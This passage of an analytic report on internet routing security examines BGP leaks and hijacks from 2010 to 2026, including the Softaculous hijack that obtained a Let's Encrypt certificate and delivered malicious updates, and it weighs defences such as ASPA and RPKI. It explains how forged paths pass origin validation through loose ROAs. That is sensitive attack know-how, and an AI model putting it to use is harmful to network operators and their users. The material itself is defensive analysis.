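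Counts of the prefixes vary. Toonk (2010), in *Chinese BGP hijack, putting things into perspective*, used BGPmon's data to count about 37,000, or 11% of the routing table at the time. Hiran, Carlsson and Gill, in *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, found 43,357 in data from public route collectors, although their summary gives about 50,000. The number recorded also depended on the collector's location, with 11,413 in London and 35,957 in Palo Alto.

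The incident was technically a hijack, because AS23724 announced itself as the origin of the routes, but it probably began as a leak. Hiran and colleagues excluded Chinese networks with poor coverage in the collectors' data and found that fewer than 1% of the remaining false routes were more specific than the genuine ones. A router announcing its entire table to its neighbours would be expected to produce this pattern, whereas an attacker who wanted the traffic would have announced more specific routes.

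Toonk also argued for an accident on the grounds that the false routes covered about 83% of the prefixes registered in China, compared with about 8% of those registered in the United States. He asked why an attacker would hijack its own country's addresses. The false routes also covered US Senate and Defense Department prefixes, but with so many routes involved, some were bound to belong to government bodies. Hiran and colleagues also lean towards an accident, but insist that routing data alone cannot establish intent.

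### What "15% of the internet" measured

The incident became famous seven months later, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China reported that routers had sent traffic for "about 15 percent of the Internet's destinations" through Chinese servers. Press accounts soon misreported this as 15% of the world's internet traffic.

The commission's "destinations" are routes, which differ enormously in how much traffic they attract. One /24 may contain a popular website and another a branch office's printers. According to IT World Canada, Labovitz traced the 15% figure to dividing about 40,000 affected routes by the 340,000 in the whole table. That gives about 12%, and only the highest count of affected routes, 50,000, comes close to 15%. Watson (2010), in *FUD*, a message to the NANOG operators' mailing list, clarified that he had meant 15% of prefixes, not traffic. According to Camp's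 later article, China Telecom announced 15% of all IPv4 *space*, which is a third quantity because prefixes differ in size.

According to Hiran and colleagues' summary, Arbor's measurements showed no significant rise in traffic entering China Telecom that day. Bob Poortinga guessed that 1% to 2% of traffic was misrouted, in a message quoted in Rawdon's *FUD* (2010). Softpedia (2010) reported a researcher's figure of 0.015%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 100, so neither deserves much confidence, but both are far below 15%.

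Labovitz, by contrast, understated the spread when he told eWEEK that the false information "didn't propagate". Hiran and colleagues identified 44 networks that sent traffic towards China Telecom because of it. The Australian academic network AARNet chose the false route for 75% of the prefixes, while the carrier Hurricane Electric did so for 44% and NTT for 33%.

Some of the diverted packets still reached their destinations. Hiran and colleagues examined traceroutes, test probes that record the networks along a path, and found 1,124 that the incident had diverted into China Telecom. Of these, 479 left China Telecom towards their destination, and 357 got an answer. The other 645 ended inside China Telecom's networks, which suggests that much traffic was lost. Camp's "tremendous loss of traffic" and the commission's worry about interception are therefore both partly right.

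China Telecom could forward the packets it received to their destination only through a neighbour that had not switched to its announced route. In one case that Hiran and colleagues reconstructed, AT&T switched to China Telecom's route because it was shorter. Level 3 kept its existing route through Verizon, a customer, because it preferred customer routes to those from peers. China Telecom could therefore hand the packets to Level 3, which delivered them.

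### Two leaks in June 2019

Safe Host, the Swiss data-centre company, had a BGP session with China Telecom in Frankfurt. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that at 09:43 UTC on 6 June 2019 Safe Host unintentionally began passing on to China Telecom routes that it had learned from other networks. China Telecom announced them to the rest of the internet, and traffic for several large European mobile operators, including Swisscom, KPN and Bouygues Telecom, then ran through its network.

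APNIC's *Large European routing leak sends traffic through China Telecom* (2019) puts the leak at over 70,000 routes, some of which circulated for more than two hours. APNIC's *One year of BGP (in)security* (2020), a later analysis by the monitoring company Catchpoint, counts more than 40,000 IPv4 routes. Silicon Republic's *For hours, huge amounts of European mobile traffic were rerouted through China* estimates 368 million addresses, about 8.6% of all possible IPv4 addresses, though this again does not measure traffic.

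The second leak, on 24 June, did more visible damage. DQE Communications, a regional provider in Pennsylvania, used a route optimizer, a program that automatically adjusts routes to make better use of a network's links. Such programs can split other companies' prefixes into more-specific ones, which are meant to stay inside the network. DQE sent these routes to a customer, the metals manufacturer Allegheny Technologies, which also bought transit from Verizon and passed the routes to it. Verizon accepted them and announced them to everyone else.

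Public collectors recorded the false routes to Cloudflare's addresses from 10:34 to 12:38 UTC, according to BTW Media's *Cloudflare the June 2019 route leak and accountability beyond the network edge*. A quick count by Toonk, reproduced in Cloudflare's *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (2019), found about 2,400 affected networks, with Cloudflare hit hardest. Cloudflare had an interest in blaming Verizon, but *Cloudflare users burned by internet routing pile up*, by the monitoring company ThousandEyes, confirms the diversion from the company's own measurements and adds that the leak also diverted routes to Amazon's cloud service.

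Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* describes many websites as unavailable "from large parts of the Internet". If that is right, the leak probably counts as a regional disruption, because users lost many unrelated sites at once.

This leak was worse than the 2010 incident for two reasons. The leaked routes to Cloudflare were more specific than the genuine ones, so any router that accepted them used them, however good its existing path was. The traffic also went to networks far too small to carry it. *BGP super-blunder*, a press account republished by the Internet Society, describes DQE and Allegheny being overwhelmed by the load. China Telecom, by contrast, had enough capacity in 2010 to forward much of the traffic it attracted.

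### The export rule, and what happens when a network breaks it

The rule that a network announces routes learned from a provider or peer only to its customers is based on who pays for the traffic. A network that carried traffic between two of its providers would be paying both of them.

In the earlier example, the university, AS 64499, learned the route to the company's /16 from its national carrier, AS 64498. Suppose the university also buys transit from a second carrier, AS 64500, on another continent.

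1. An engineer at the university deletes a filter by mistake, and the university's router offers the company's route to AS 64500.
2. AS 64500 sees a route from a customer. It already has a shorter one from a peer, but it prefers customer routes and switches.
3. AS 64500 now applies the export rule correctly. Customer routes may go to everyone, so it announces this one to its customers, its peers and its own providers.
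4. Any provider of AS 64500 also sees a customer route, prefers it for the same reason, and announces it to all its neighbours.
5. Traffic for the company from a large part of the world heads for the university's access link. The link fills, and the university's routers drop most of the packets, along with the university's own.

The university broke the rule once. Everyone after that followed it, and the rule that should have contained the route spread it instead.

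A leak spreads this way only if the first carrier accepts the route. If AS 64500 had had a list of the prefixes the university could legitimately announce, it would have refused the route at the second step. The routes leaked by Safe Host and Allegheny could spread worldwide only through China Telecom, Verizon or a similar carrier.

An intruder who controlled just one router at a company with two providers could therefore start a leak. Getting a provider to accept the leaked routes is harder, because it depends on how carefully the provider filters that customer. The intruder could find a careless provider only by trial or from past incidents, and each failed attempt would leave a trace in the provider's logs that someone might notice.

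### How peering affects reach

*Chinese BGP incident* (2010), a network engineer's commentary, points out that most networks ignored the false routes in 2010 because they had better ones. To see why those routes were better, Hiran and colleagues examined the 357 probes that had passed through China Telecom and received an answer. The neighbour that delivered the packets had a shorter path to the destination in 54% of them, a path through a customer in 39%, and an equally good path in 5%.

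Direct peering produces such short paths. When a broadband provider connects directly to a video service, its path to the service is one network long, and no leak through a third carrier can be shorter. If the provider gives both routes equal preference, it stays on the direct link, and its customers notice nothing. The largest services have the most direct links, so a leak may include their prefixes and still attract little of their traffic. This is probably a large part of why a tenth of the routes in 2010 did not attract a tenth of the traffic.

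The protection fails in two cases. A more-specific route overrides even a direct link, as happened to Cloudflare in 2019. A provider that receives the leaked route from one of its own customers will also probably prefer that route to the peer's.

Peering can also shorten the path a false route takes to a network. AT&T received China Telecom's announcements over a direct session. Hiran and colleagues found that China Telecom's direct neighbours had an average of 85 prefixes among the false routes, compared with nine for all affected networks. A carrier's neighbours tend to be large networks with more prefixes, so the difference does not prove that peering with China Telecom was itself dangerous.

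An error at one carrier spreads further in a country that depends on only a few. Curator, a Moscow company that sells protection against traffic floods, ranks countries by the share of their address blocks that would become unreachable if their most critical network failed. Sostav's *Устойчивость Рунета достигла максимума за десятилетие* reports 2026 values of 0.9% for Brazil, 1.6% for the United Kingdom, 4.7% for Russia and 6.4% for the United States. Curator credits Russia's result to its many peering links, transit routes and spare channels.

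These percentages describe the sudden loss of one network. In a leak, the carrier keeps working and draws in traffic that should have gone elsewhere, so a country could rank well and still be harmed by one. The ranking also gives every address block the same weight, although one network can matter far more than its share of blocks suggests. Curator itself is an example, because its filtering machines carry visitors' traffic to customers that include banks, news agencies and the classifieds site Avito. On 8 October 2026, a mistake during maintenance there made dozens of Russian websites unreachable, according to CNews' *Найден неожиданный виновный в гигантском сбое Рунета* (2026). Curator said it had contained the fault within half an hour.

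### Four defences against leaks

Address holders use public databases called routing registries to record which AS may originate which prefix. A provider's software can turn these entries into a filter that lists the prefixes each customer may announce and rejects everything else. Correct filters would have stopped the Allegheny leak at Verizon, the first carrier, and the Safe Host leak at China Telecom.

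Registry entries are often out of date, and some registries do little to check who writes them. An intruder who can edit a customer's entries can also make the filter accept more prefixes. This kind of filtering works best for small customers. A list for two large carriers would have to contain a vast number of prefixes, so large carriers commonly trust each other's routes, and once one of them accepts a leak, the others tend to accept it too.

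A participant in the NANOG thread *[BGP Hijack] AS202734 hijacked multiple Chinese Carriers on May 16-17* called registry filtering widespread in 2026 but gave no measurements. Filters are private settings, so outsiders mostly learn that one is missing when a leak gets through.

**Prefix limits.** An operator can set a maximum number of prefixes for each session, after which the router raises an alarm or closes the session. This method is crude, but it needs no registry. A customer that normally announces 40 prefixes and suddenly announces 37,000 has plainly made a mistake, and a limit of a few hundred would have ended the 2010 incident almost at once. China Telecom would have had to apply that limit to its own data-centre network. Alternatively, carriers abroad could have limited their sessions with China Telecom, but a sensible limit for those sessions is much harder to choose.

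A prefix limit doesn't stop a small false announcement, such as the single /24 that Pakistan Telecom used to take YouTube offline. Triggering the limit closes the session, which also removes the customer's genuine routes, so operators have a reason to set it high. An intruder who knew the limit could stay below it by leaking only the prefixes they were targeting. Carriers' limits are as hard to see from outside as their filters, so it is difficult to tell how many carriers use tight ones.

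RFC 9234, the internet standard for BGP roles, aims to prevent route leaks. Neighbouring routers refuse to connect if their declared roles conflict. When a provider sends a route to a customer, or a network sends one to a peer, the sender's router attaches an Only-to-Customer mark containing the sender's AS number.

In the example, AS 64498 marks the company's route when sending it to the university. The mark should stop the university's router from offering the route to AS 64500, even with the filter gone. If the university's equipment does not support the standard, it normally passes the mark along unread, and AS 64500 can see that a customer has offered it a route meant only for customers. The leak can therefore be caught if just one network before it and one after it support the standard, and neither has to maintain a list.

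The marking would not have helped in 2010, because AS23724 announced the routes as if it were their origin, which would have erased any mark along with the old path. A dishonest network can remove the mark in the same way. Malformed marks can also make routers drop connections, as Qrator Labs' *The case of mysterious BGP session resets* describes.

Qrator Labs sells the same kind of flood protection as Curator and runs a routing monitor. In its *Q3 2024 DDoS, Bots and BGP Incidents Statistics and Overview*, the company credits the standard with stopping a global leak between internet exchanges. Two of the standard's five authors worked at Qrator Labs, according to its *Repairing the RPKIViews H1 2026 Archives*, so the company is hardly a neutral judge. Even so, it says deployment is still at an early stage.

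The Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) are a voluntary code. Operators who join promise to filter their customers' announcements, keep their contact details current and publish which routes they intend to announce. The contact details may matter as much as the filtering, because many leaks end when an engineer at one network reaches an engineer at another.

The code adds no technical check, so a member whose filters have fallen out of date is hard to tell from any other member. According to a MANRS newsletter (2025), the Dutch research group SIDN Labs presented a testbed in September 2025 to find out whether routing-security compliance tests were feasible. Until such tests are routine, membership is better evidence of an operator's intentions than of how its routers behave.

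Origin validation does little to stop route leaks, because a leaked route usually keeps its genuine origin and passes the check. It can catch a leak only if the origin has changed or the prefix is longer than the ROA permits.

### Curator's count for the third quarter of 2026

Curator recorded 11 global route leaks and one global hijack between July and September 2026, a total it called anomalously high, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов*. Compared with a year earlier, 38.2% fewer networks were responsible for hijacks, but only 6.4% fewer were responsible for leaks. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет лихорадит*, gives the same figures and links to Curator's full report.

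Curator profits when customers worry about such incidents, so the adjective it used is worth checking against data from earlier quarters, which Qrator Labs has published. Curator and Qrator Labs apparently report the same data. Curator's second-quarter figures in CNews' *C начала 2026 г. число DDoS-атак выросло на 140,7%* (2026) for the longest attack, the average length of attack and the share of multi-method attacks are identical to those in Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026).

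| Period | Global leaks | Global hijacks | Leaking networks, monthly average | Hijacking networks, monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33 | 5 | 1,977 | 10,412 |
| 2025 | 25 | 5 | 1,966 | 8,587 |
| Q2 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1,996 | 6,047 |
| Q3 2026 | 11 | 1 | 6.4% below Q3 2025 | 38.2% below Q3 2025 |

The quarter's eleven leaks were nearly three times the four in Qrator Labs' *Q3 2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview*, but only one more than the ten in its *Q2 2025 DDoS, bots and BGP incidents statistics and overview*. The average in 2024 was more than eight a quarter. Including the seven leaks in Qrator Labs' *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026), the first nine months of 2026 produced 25, as many as the whole of 2025. So 2026 is worse than 2025, but "anomalous" is too strong a word for this quarter.

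The annual figures in the table have other weaknesses. They come from Qrator Labs' *2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026), which describes the fall from 33 leaks to 25 as 37% in one place and roughly a third in another, although it is 24%. Qrator Labs counts an incident as global when it passes thresholds for the number of prefixes and networks affected and for how far it spreads, but the company does not give the values of those thresholds, so nobody else can repeat the count. The count also does not measure how many people lost a connection.

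The contrast between hijacks and leaks is more convincing, because it has lasted for several quarters and has a plausible cause. Curator attributes the fall in hijacks to the spread of ROAs. RFC 9234 and ASPA, which target leaks, are much less common. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted ASPA records from 4,136 networks in November, about 5% of the total.

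Part of the fall may be because monitors see fewer of the invalid routes. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* reports that a typical route that fails origin validation now reaches two of the company's observation points, compared with about 596 for one that passes. A network may therefore make the same mistake as before and never appear in the statistics. The owner of the addresses is then almost as well off as if the mistake had not happened, but the count of hijacking networks is a poor measure of how many people are attempting hijacks. Most of the 6,047 networks counted in the second quarter cannot have been attackers, since that would be roughly one network in thirteen.

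## Hijacks of 2026 that passed origin validation

Origin validation makes signed addresses harder to hijack, but it can accept a forged path that ends in the real holder's AS number. In August 2026 an attacker used such a path to send malware to a software company's customers. Others forged paths to unused French and American addresses in April, and to Chinese carriers' addresses from July to October.

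### The Softaculous hijack, 28 to 30 August 2026

Softaculous makes Virtualizor, a control panel that hosting companies use to create and manage virtual servers. Its update server, customer portal and billing site had addresses in 162.55.80.0/24, which belongs to the German hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner, AS24940, announced the whole of 162.55.0.0/16 and did not announce the /24 separately.

At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route to the /24 appeared in the global table. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) traces it to NexonHost (AS62390), a hosting provider that bought transit from Zet.net. The path ended in Hetzner's AS number, as if Hetzner had given the route to NexonHost. Madory thinks somebody had either broken into NexonHost or become its customer and exploited gaps in its security. No other network was announcing the /24, so every router that accepted the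 false route used it.

The false route appeared and disappeared repeatedly during the night. At 08:44 on 29 August, nearly 12 hours after the hijack began, Hetzner announced the /24 itself, and traffic returned within about 20 minutes. By 14:10 Hetzner had withdrawn its /24. The attacker resumed at 19:55 and continued until 05:45 on 30 August, when Hetzner announced the /24 again and left it in place.

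In its own account, *Security Incident* (2026), Virtualizor complains that Hetzner never warned it and acted only after repeated requests. The company estimates the hijack's reach from 368 networks that feed RIPE's route collectors. While the false route was spreading, typically 266 of them (72%) sent traffic for the /24 towards the attacker.

The hijack was less steady than that figure suggests. On the first night, the false route was widespread in only 26 of the company's 71 ten-minute snapshots, and in most of the others a single network had it. On the second night, it was widespread in 53 of 59 snapshots. The share of networks diverted averaged about 28% over all 33 hours. Virtualizor attributes much of this to flap damping, a setting that makes a router temporarily ignore a route that keeps changing. It also warns that snapshots taken between the full copies of the routing table that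 RIPE saves every eight hours may miss networks.

Madory concluded that some networks had filtered the false route, because it spread somewhat less widely than Hetzner's own /24. Damping may also explain part of the difference, since Virtualizor found that all 368 networks had carried the false route at some point.

Operators on RIPE's mailing list were more interested in why Zet.net had accepted the route. One participant in the thread *RTBH and RPKI* (2026) checked the registry lists of networks that NexonHost and Zet.net said they carried. Hetzner was on neither list. A customer filter built from those lists would have stopped the hijack at the first provider, so the participant assumed there was no filter.

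### How the attacker obtained a certificate

A diverted visitor would normally have seen a warning, because the attacker's server should not have had a TLS certificate for Softaculous's domains. Websites use these certificates to prove their identity, and a certificate authority issues them to whoever controls a domain name. But certificate authorities usually test control of a domain by connecting to it over the internet, so an attacker whose hijack also diverts the test can pass it.

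Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that issues certificates automatically, defends against this by running the test from several places around the world and issuing a certificate only if enough of them agree. A hijack that affects one region should fail, because test points elsewhere still reach the real server. But the false /24 had no competing announcement anywhere and had spread so widely that the attacker controlled enough of the answers to pass the test. Let's Encrypt issued a valid certificate for 26 names, including those of the update servers.

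Virtualizor's update program did not check packages for a cryptographic signature, so a server that looked for updates while its traffic was diverted could download the attacker's package over an apparently secure connection and install it. SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* describes two days of malicious updates, but the false route was active for only about 22 hours, with many interruptions, and a server was exposed only if it checked for updates while the route was active.

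Softaculous believes that "a handful of servers" installed the package. It cannot list them because their requests went to the attacker and never appeared in its own logs. Хакер's *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026) reports that one hosting company, AlbaHost, examined 34 of its hypervisors (machines that each run many virtual servers) and found five compromised. Five at one customer makes a total of "a handful" seem low, though both could be right. The malicious code ran with full administrator rights and added a key that let the attacker log in again later.

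The purpose is still unclear. A list participant who signed as Hank (2026) asked where the money was in an attack that had taken so much preparation. Control of a hypervisor may have been the goal, since it exposes every virtual server on the machine, but nobody has published evidence of how the attacker used it. People who logged in to the customer portal or entered card details during the hijack may also have sent that information to the attacker, and Softaculous told them to change their passwords.

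Hetzner's announcements repaired the routing but did not fix machines that had already installed the package. Softaculous released a version of Virtualizor with a tool that looks for traces of the attack, and said it would begin signing its packages.

### Why the false route was valid

Hetzner's ROA covered 162.55.0.0/16 and allowed any length down to /24.

The company from the earlier examples, AS 64496, shows what difference that makes. It announces 10.20.0.0/16 and nothing else. The attacker, AS 64511, can announce either the /16 or a /24 inside it, and can put either number at the end of the path. The result of origin validation depends on which of two ROAs the company has signed:

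| Announcement | ROA permits only the /16 | ROA permits /16 to /24 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own /16 | Valid | Valid |
| A /24 ending in the attacker's number | Invalid: wrong origin and too long | Invalid: wrong origin |
| A /24 ending in the company's number | Invalid: too long | **Valid** |
| The attacker's /16, ending in the company's number | Valid | Valid |

The two ROAs give different results only for a /24 announcement whose path ends in the company's AS number, which is the kind the attacker used against Softaculous. The looser ROA authorises one /16, two /17s, four /18s and so on up to 256 /24s, for a total of 511 prefixes. The company announces one of them and nobody announces the other 510, so a false announcement of any of those 510 has no competitor of the same length.

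With the stricter ROA, the attacker can still forge an announcement for the /16 that passes origin validation. But routers then compare it with the genuine /16 on preference and path length, and the forged origin makes the attacker's path one network longer. Some networks close to the attacker may still choose it. Bryton Herdes of Cloudflare said in *RTBH and RPKI* that a minimal ROA would have made the Softaculous hijack much less effective.

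We can estimate how much a stricter ROA would have reduced the hijack's reach from routes that break a length limit by mistake. The Italian carrier WIND TRE announces 34 routes that its own ROAs do not allow, 19 of them because they are too specific. IPinfo found that none of the 34 reached more than 77 of its observation points, compared with about 617 for the correctly signed blocks around them. If a stricter ROA had also cut the reach of the false /24 to about an eighth, Let's Encrypt's test points would probably have disagreed with one another. Madory thinks this would have prevented the certificate, and Antonis Chariton (2026), who had alerted the RIPE list to the hijack, was "almost certain" of it.

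### The advice on length limits, and what it costs

The internet specification RFC 9319 recommends that operators leave the maximum length out of their ROAs except in certain circumstances. A ROA without one permits only the exact prefix it lists. An operator that announces a /16 and two /24s should sign for only those three prefixes.

This advice predates August. In 2022, an attacker diverted 256 Amazon addresses used by Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Amazon's ROA also permitted /24s, and the attacker put an Amazon AS number at the end of the path. The hijack lasted about two and a half hours and brought in roughly $235,000, according to Ipregistry. Amazon has since matched its ROAs to the routes it announces. The company blog Everywan found in RIPE's records that Hetzner's ROA allowed /24s from at least March 2021 until 2 September 2026, three days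 after the 2026 hijack ended.

Some operators keep loose ROAs so that they can announce a /24 quickly, for instance to steer traffic through a service that filters out attack floods. Hetzner's loose ROA likewise made its own /24 valid at once. A strict ROA would have caused a delay, but that seems acceptable because Hetzner took almost 12 hours to respond anyway and would have had far less traffic to win back.

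Madory adds that monitoring could have caught the hijack early, because the new /24 reached almost every observation point through NexonHost, a small provider that had suddenly become the only way to reach part of Hetzner. The /24 might not have looked alarming by itself, since its path ended in Hetzner's AS number.

None of this stops an attacker from getting a BGP session. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes an attacker who got one without breaking into a router, by posing as the holder of an AS number and asking a multinational provider for a connection. The provider enabled BGP without properly checking the customer's corporate identity or whether the customer owned the domain it used. The attacker then sent short, random announcements under the stolen number, some of which passed validation because of loose ROAs. The provider closed the session after the registries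 and the real holder confirmed the fraud.

### Forged paths to unused addresses, April 2026

Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other network abuse, reported a series of hijacks in April in which attackers invented almost the whole path. Herdes, Walters and Zhang examined some of them for Cloudflare in *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*.

One announcement covered 131,072 addresses belonging to the French telecom company Orange. According to its path, an unused Orange network in France was buying transit from an internet provider in Mexico, which bought it from a Mexican hosting company. Another path listed Cloudflare as carrying traffic for an unused AS number belonging to the American company Charter. Cloudflare checked its own records and found that it had no connection with that network.

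Spamhaus traced the traffic to a network connected to the provider Gcore in Chicago. The traffic never passed through Mexico or Cloudflare. Herdes and colleagues concluded that the hijacker had picked unused addresses, invented a path to them that omitted its own network number, and sent that path to Gcore, which passed it on.

Taking over unused addresses disconnects nobody, but it provides a large supply of addresses with a respectable owner, which would be useful for sending spam or hiding the source of an attack. Herdes and colleagues note that the method helps conceal the hijacker's identity, but they do not claim to know the hijacker's purpose.

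### The campaign against Chinese carriers, June to October 2026

A longer campaign began on 10 June. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs it from public archives of routing data and links it to two AS numbers, AS402425 and AS198474.

Until 7 July, the two networks announced 13 /24s from larger blocks held by China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. BGPKIT calls these forged origins, although the networks used their own AS numbers as the origin, not the carriers'. None of the 13 prefixes had a ROA, so origin validation returned "not found" and routers accepted the announcements. The announcements came in bursts with a median length of five and a half minutes. On 6 July both networks stopped in the same second, which suggests that one operator controlled them. Twelve of the 13 prefixes now have ROAs that would make the same announcements invalid.

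The method changed on 19 July, when AS402425 began to appear in the middle of paths that ended in a Chinese carrier's genuine AS number, as if the carrier were its customer. The first six prefixes belonged to China Unicom and contained about 1.44 million addresses, compared with 256 in each of the June routes. On 1 August, a snapshot contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with such paths, through six upstream providers. The number of prefixes then fell to 225 and later to 76, where it stayed from 29 September to 14 October. BGPKIT found none after that.

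BGPKIT first thought the campaign ended on 7 July, because it had searched only for routes that named one of the two networks as the origin. It found the other three months when it searched whole paths. Anyone who counts hijacks by looking only for wrong origins would also miss such routes, which is another reason to be cautious about the fall in hijacking networks that Curator reported.

The later figures come from one snapshot a day at one collector, so they could miss short bursts. Only one of the networks feeding that collector reported the six prefixes on 19 July. A participant in a NANOG list thread about an alleged hijack of Chinese carriers in May, *AS202734 hijacked multiple Chinese Carriers on May 16-17*, warned against this kind of evidence. The routes in that case had appeared on a single monitoring site and, by the participant's account, had never reached the wider internet.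 BGPKIT's evidence for July is weak, but its evidence for August is much stronger because six providers carried the routes.

Even good documentation of a route does not show how much traffic followed it. A forged path to a prefix that the carrier already announces has to compete with the carrier's own route, and a distant network may never choose it. If it does, the hijacker can read the packets and pass them on, discard them, or learn which providers accept the forgery. The June bursts look more like tests than attempts to keep anyone offline, but the public record does not establish what the operator wanted.

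### ASPA: checking who provides transit to whom

ASPA is meant to catch such paths. Networks publish signed lists of their transit providers, and other networks compare each step of a path with these lists. Each comparison has three possible results: the second network in the step is on the first one's list, it is missing from the list, or the first network has not published a list.

Suppose a company, AS 64496, has signed a list naming AS 64497 as its only provider. The attacker, AS 64511, announces the company's /16 to its own provider with the path 64511, 64496. The route passes origin validation. But the attacker's provider expects a route from a customer to have passed from customer to provider at every step. The path implies that AS 64511 provides transit to the company. AS 64511 isn't on the company's list, so the attacker's provider rejects the route.

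The attacker can try to make the path look valid by inserting the company's real provider, so that it becomes 64511, 64497, 64496. The path now agrees with the company's list. If AS 64497 has also published a list, AS 64511 is missing from it and the route is invalid. If it has not, the result is "unknown", and networks accept the route because rejecting such routes would also block ordinary ones through networks without lists. The longer path also makes networks less likely to choose the route.

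ASPA would probably have worked against the Softaculous hijack if Hetzner had published a list of its providers and Zet.net had checked it. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) points out that NexonHost would not have been on that list. ASPA can also catch many route leaks, because a leaked path usually runs down to a customer and then up again.

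A network has to apply a more lenient check to routes it receives from its own provider. Such a route may have gone up from customers to providers, crossed one peering link, and gone back down to customers, so its path can legitimately include one step, at the highest point, between networks that are not customer and provider. Some forged paths fit the same pattern. ASPA also does not detect a listed provider misusing its position, and it does not check withdrawals.

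The number of networks with a published list has risen quickly. Snijders (2026), in *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*, counted 87 at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, and put the share of networks at about 0.5% in January 2026. By 26 July it was 2.54%, or 2,229 networks, according to Ipregistry. Zhang's November figure, the newest, is about 5%, and the total was growing by about 90 records a week.

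These counts give every network equal weight, but a record from a large carrier matters far more than one from a small company. Zhang examined the 70 networks that had signed statements that they have no transit provider. Fifty-three of them appeared in no path in the routing table, so their statements currently have no effect. Seven others, all large transit networks, each appeared in paths to about 80% of all prefixes. Any path that shows one of these seven as a customer contradicts its statement. But nine of the 15 networks most often named by others as their provider have published no list, which leaves a gap one step above each of their customers.

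Publishing a list also has no effect until other networks check paths against it. In January, Snijders reported that some open-source routing software could run these checks and that equipment makers were working on it. He hoped the standard would be finished in late 2026, but the rules for checking were still a draft when Zhang wrote in November.

### Checking that a neighbour names itself first

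An operator has to enter the neighbour's AS number when configuring a BGP session. The router can therefore check that every path it receives from that neighbour starts with that number, and reject the route if it doesn't.

This simpler check catches what the April hijacker did. If AS 64511 leaves itself out and sends its provider a path containing only 64496, the route appears to come straight from the company. Herdes and colleagues show that neither the provider nor its customers would detect the false path with ASPA, even if the company had published both a ROA and a provider list. The simpler check detects it because the provider's neighbour on that session is AS 64511, which is missing from the path.

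This check would not have helped Softaculous, because NexonHost's number was in the right place and only the step behind it was false. AS402425 also appeared in its forged paths to the Chinese carriers. The check also works only at the first honest network, because that network adds its own correct number and networks further along receive a path that begins correctly.

The check is optional under the 2006 BGP standard. Operators have to turn it off for some sessions because route servers, which pass routes between the members of an internet exchange, commonly leave their own number out of the path to avoid lengthening it. Turning it off too broadly makes hijacks easier, and Gcore appears to have skipped it for the hijacker's session. Deployment is hard to judge from outside because somebody has to break the rule to find out whether a network enforces it. Herdes and colleagues did this with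 two test prefixes of their own.

### BGPsec and the cost of signing every step

BGPsec, a standard since 2017, would prevent most of these forgeries. Each network along the path adds a signature that covers the route and the number of the neighbour it is sending the route to. A router at the far end can then verify that every network in the path passed the route to the next one. AS 64511 could not place the company's number at the end of a path, because it could not produce the company's signature.

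BGPsec is "essentially undeployed" because of the burden of signing at every step, according to Ipregistry's summary of an analysis by Antonio Prado for RIPE Labs. Separate servers can check ROAs in advance, but BGPsec signatures belong to individual announcements, so the router has to process them as routes arrive. With a million IPv4 routes and an average path of 4.7 networks, a full table from one neighbour would carry about five million signatures.

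An early adopter of BGPsec also gains little unless its neighbours, and their neighbours, adopt it too, because the chain of signatures breaks at the first network that does not support it. Until nearly everyone has adopted it, routers must keep accepting unsigned routes, and an attacker can send one. BGPsec would not stop leaks either, since every network in a leaked path did pass the route on. ASPA protects less against a determined forger, but it can be useful when a few large networks publish lists and check them, which explains why operators have put their effort into it.

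### Why these successes do not scale easily

The Softaculous attacker met all four requirements for 256 addresses. The attacker had a BGP session, other networks accepted the route, the route reached most of the internet for hours at a time, and it came back after the first repair. People everywhere could still use the rest of Hetzner's network and the rest of the internet. On the scale set out at the beginning, this was a serious crime against one company and its customers, well short of a regional disruption.

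To disrupt a region, an attacker would have to divert many unrelated destinations at once. Each has its own operators and may have its own ROA, with its own length limit. An AI agent could search the public ROAs for loose ones as easily as a person could, but announcing thousands of prefixes from a small hosting provider would probably exceed its transit provider's prefix limit, if the provider has set one. It would also bring complaints from thousands of sources, whereas Softaculous had to persuade one supplier to act. The attackers of 2026 mostly avoided attention by choosing unused addresses, sending announcements for five minutes at a time, or leaving almost all of a victim's network alone.

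Mass disruption would be easier in one way, because someone who only wants to cut people off can discard every packet and needs no certificate or convincing copy of a website. The 1,294 China Mobile prefixes also show that several upstream providers will accept many forged paths from the same source. But those prefixes made up only about 0.1% of the IPv4 table, and most internet users had no reason to notice them.

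A selective hijack could do wider damage indirectly, by giving the attacker access to other networks. Virtualizor runs on machines at many hosting companies, some of which have BGP sessions. If more servers had taken the malicious update, or if the hijacked company had made software for managing routers, hijacking 256 addresses might have given the attacker access to many trusted sessions. Signed packages would prevent this, because an attacker who diverts a download still cannot produce the developer's signature.

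## Routing messages that make routers drop their connections

Hijacks and leaks do harm by sending traffic the wrong way, but an announcement with a genuine route can also do harm if another part of the message is malformed. Some routers respond by closing the session that carried the message, and they lose every other route they had learned over it. Origin validation and customer filters do not stop such a message, because the sender can put the malformed part in an announcement of its own addresses.

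### How a damaged message travels

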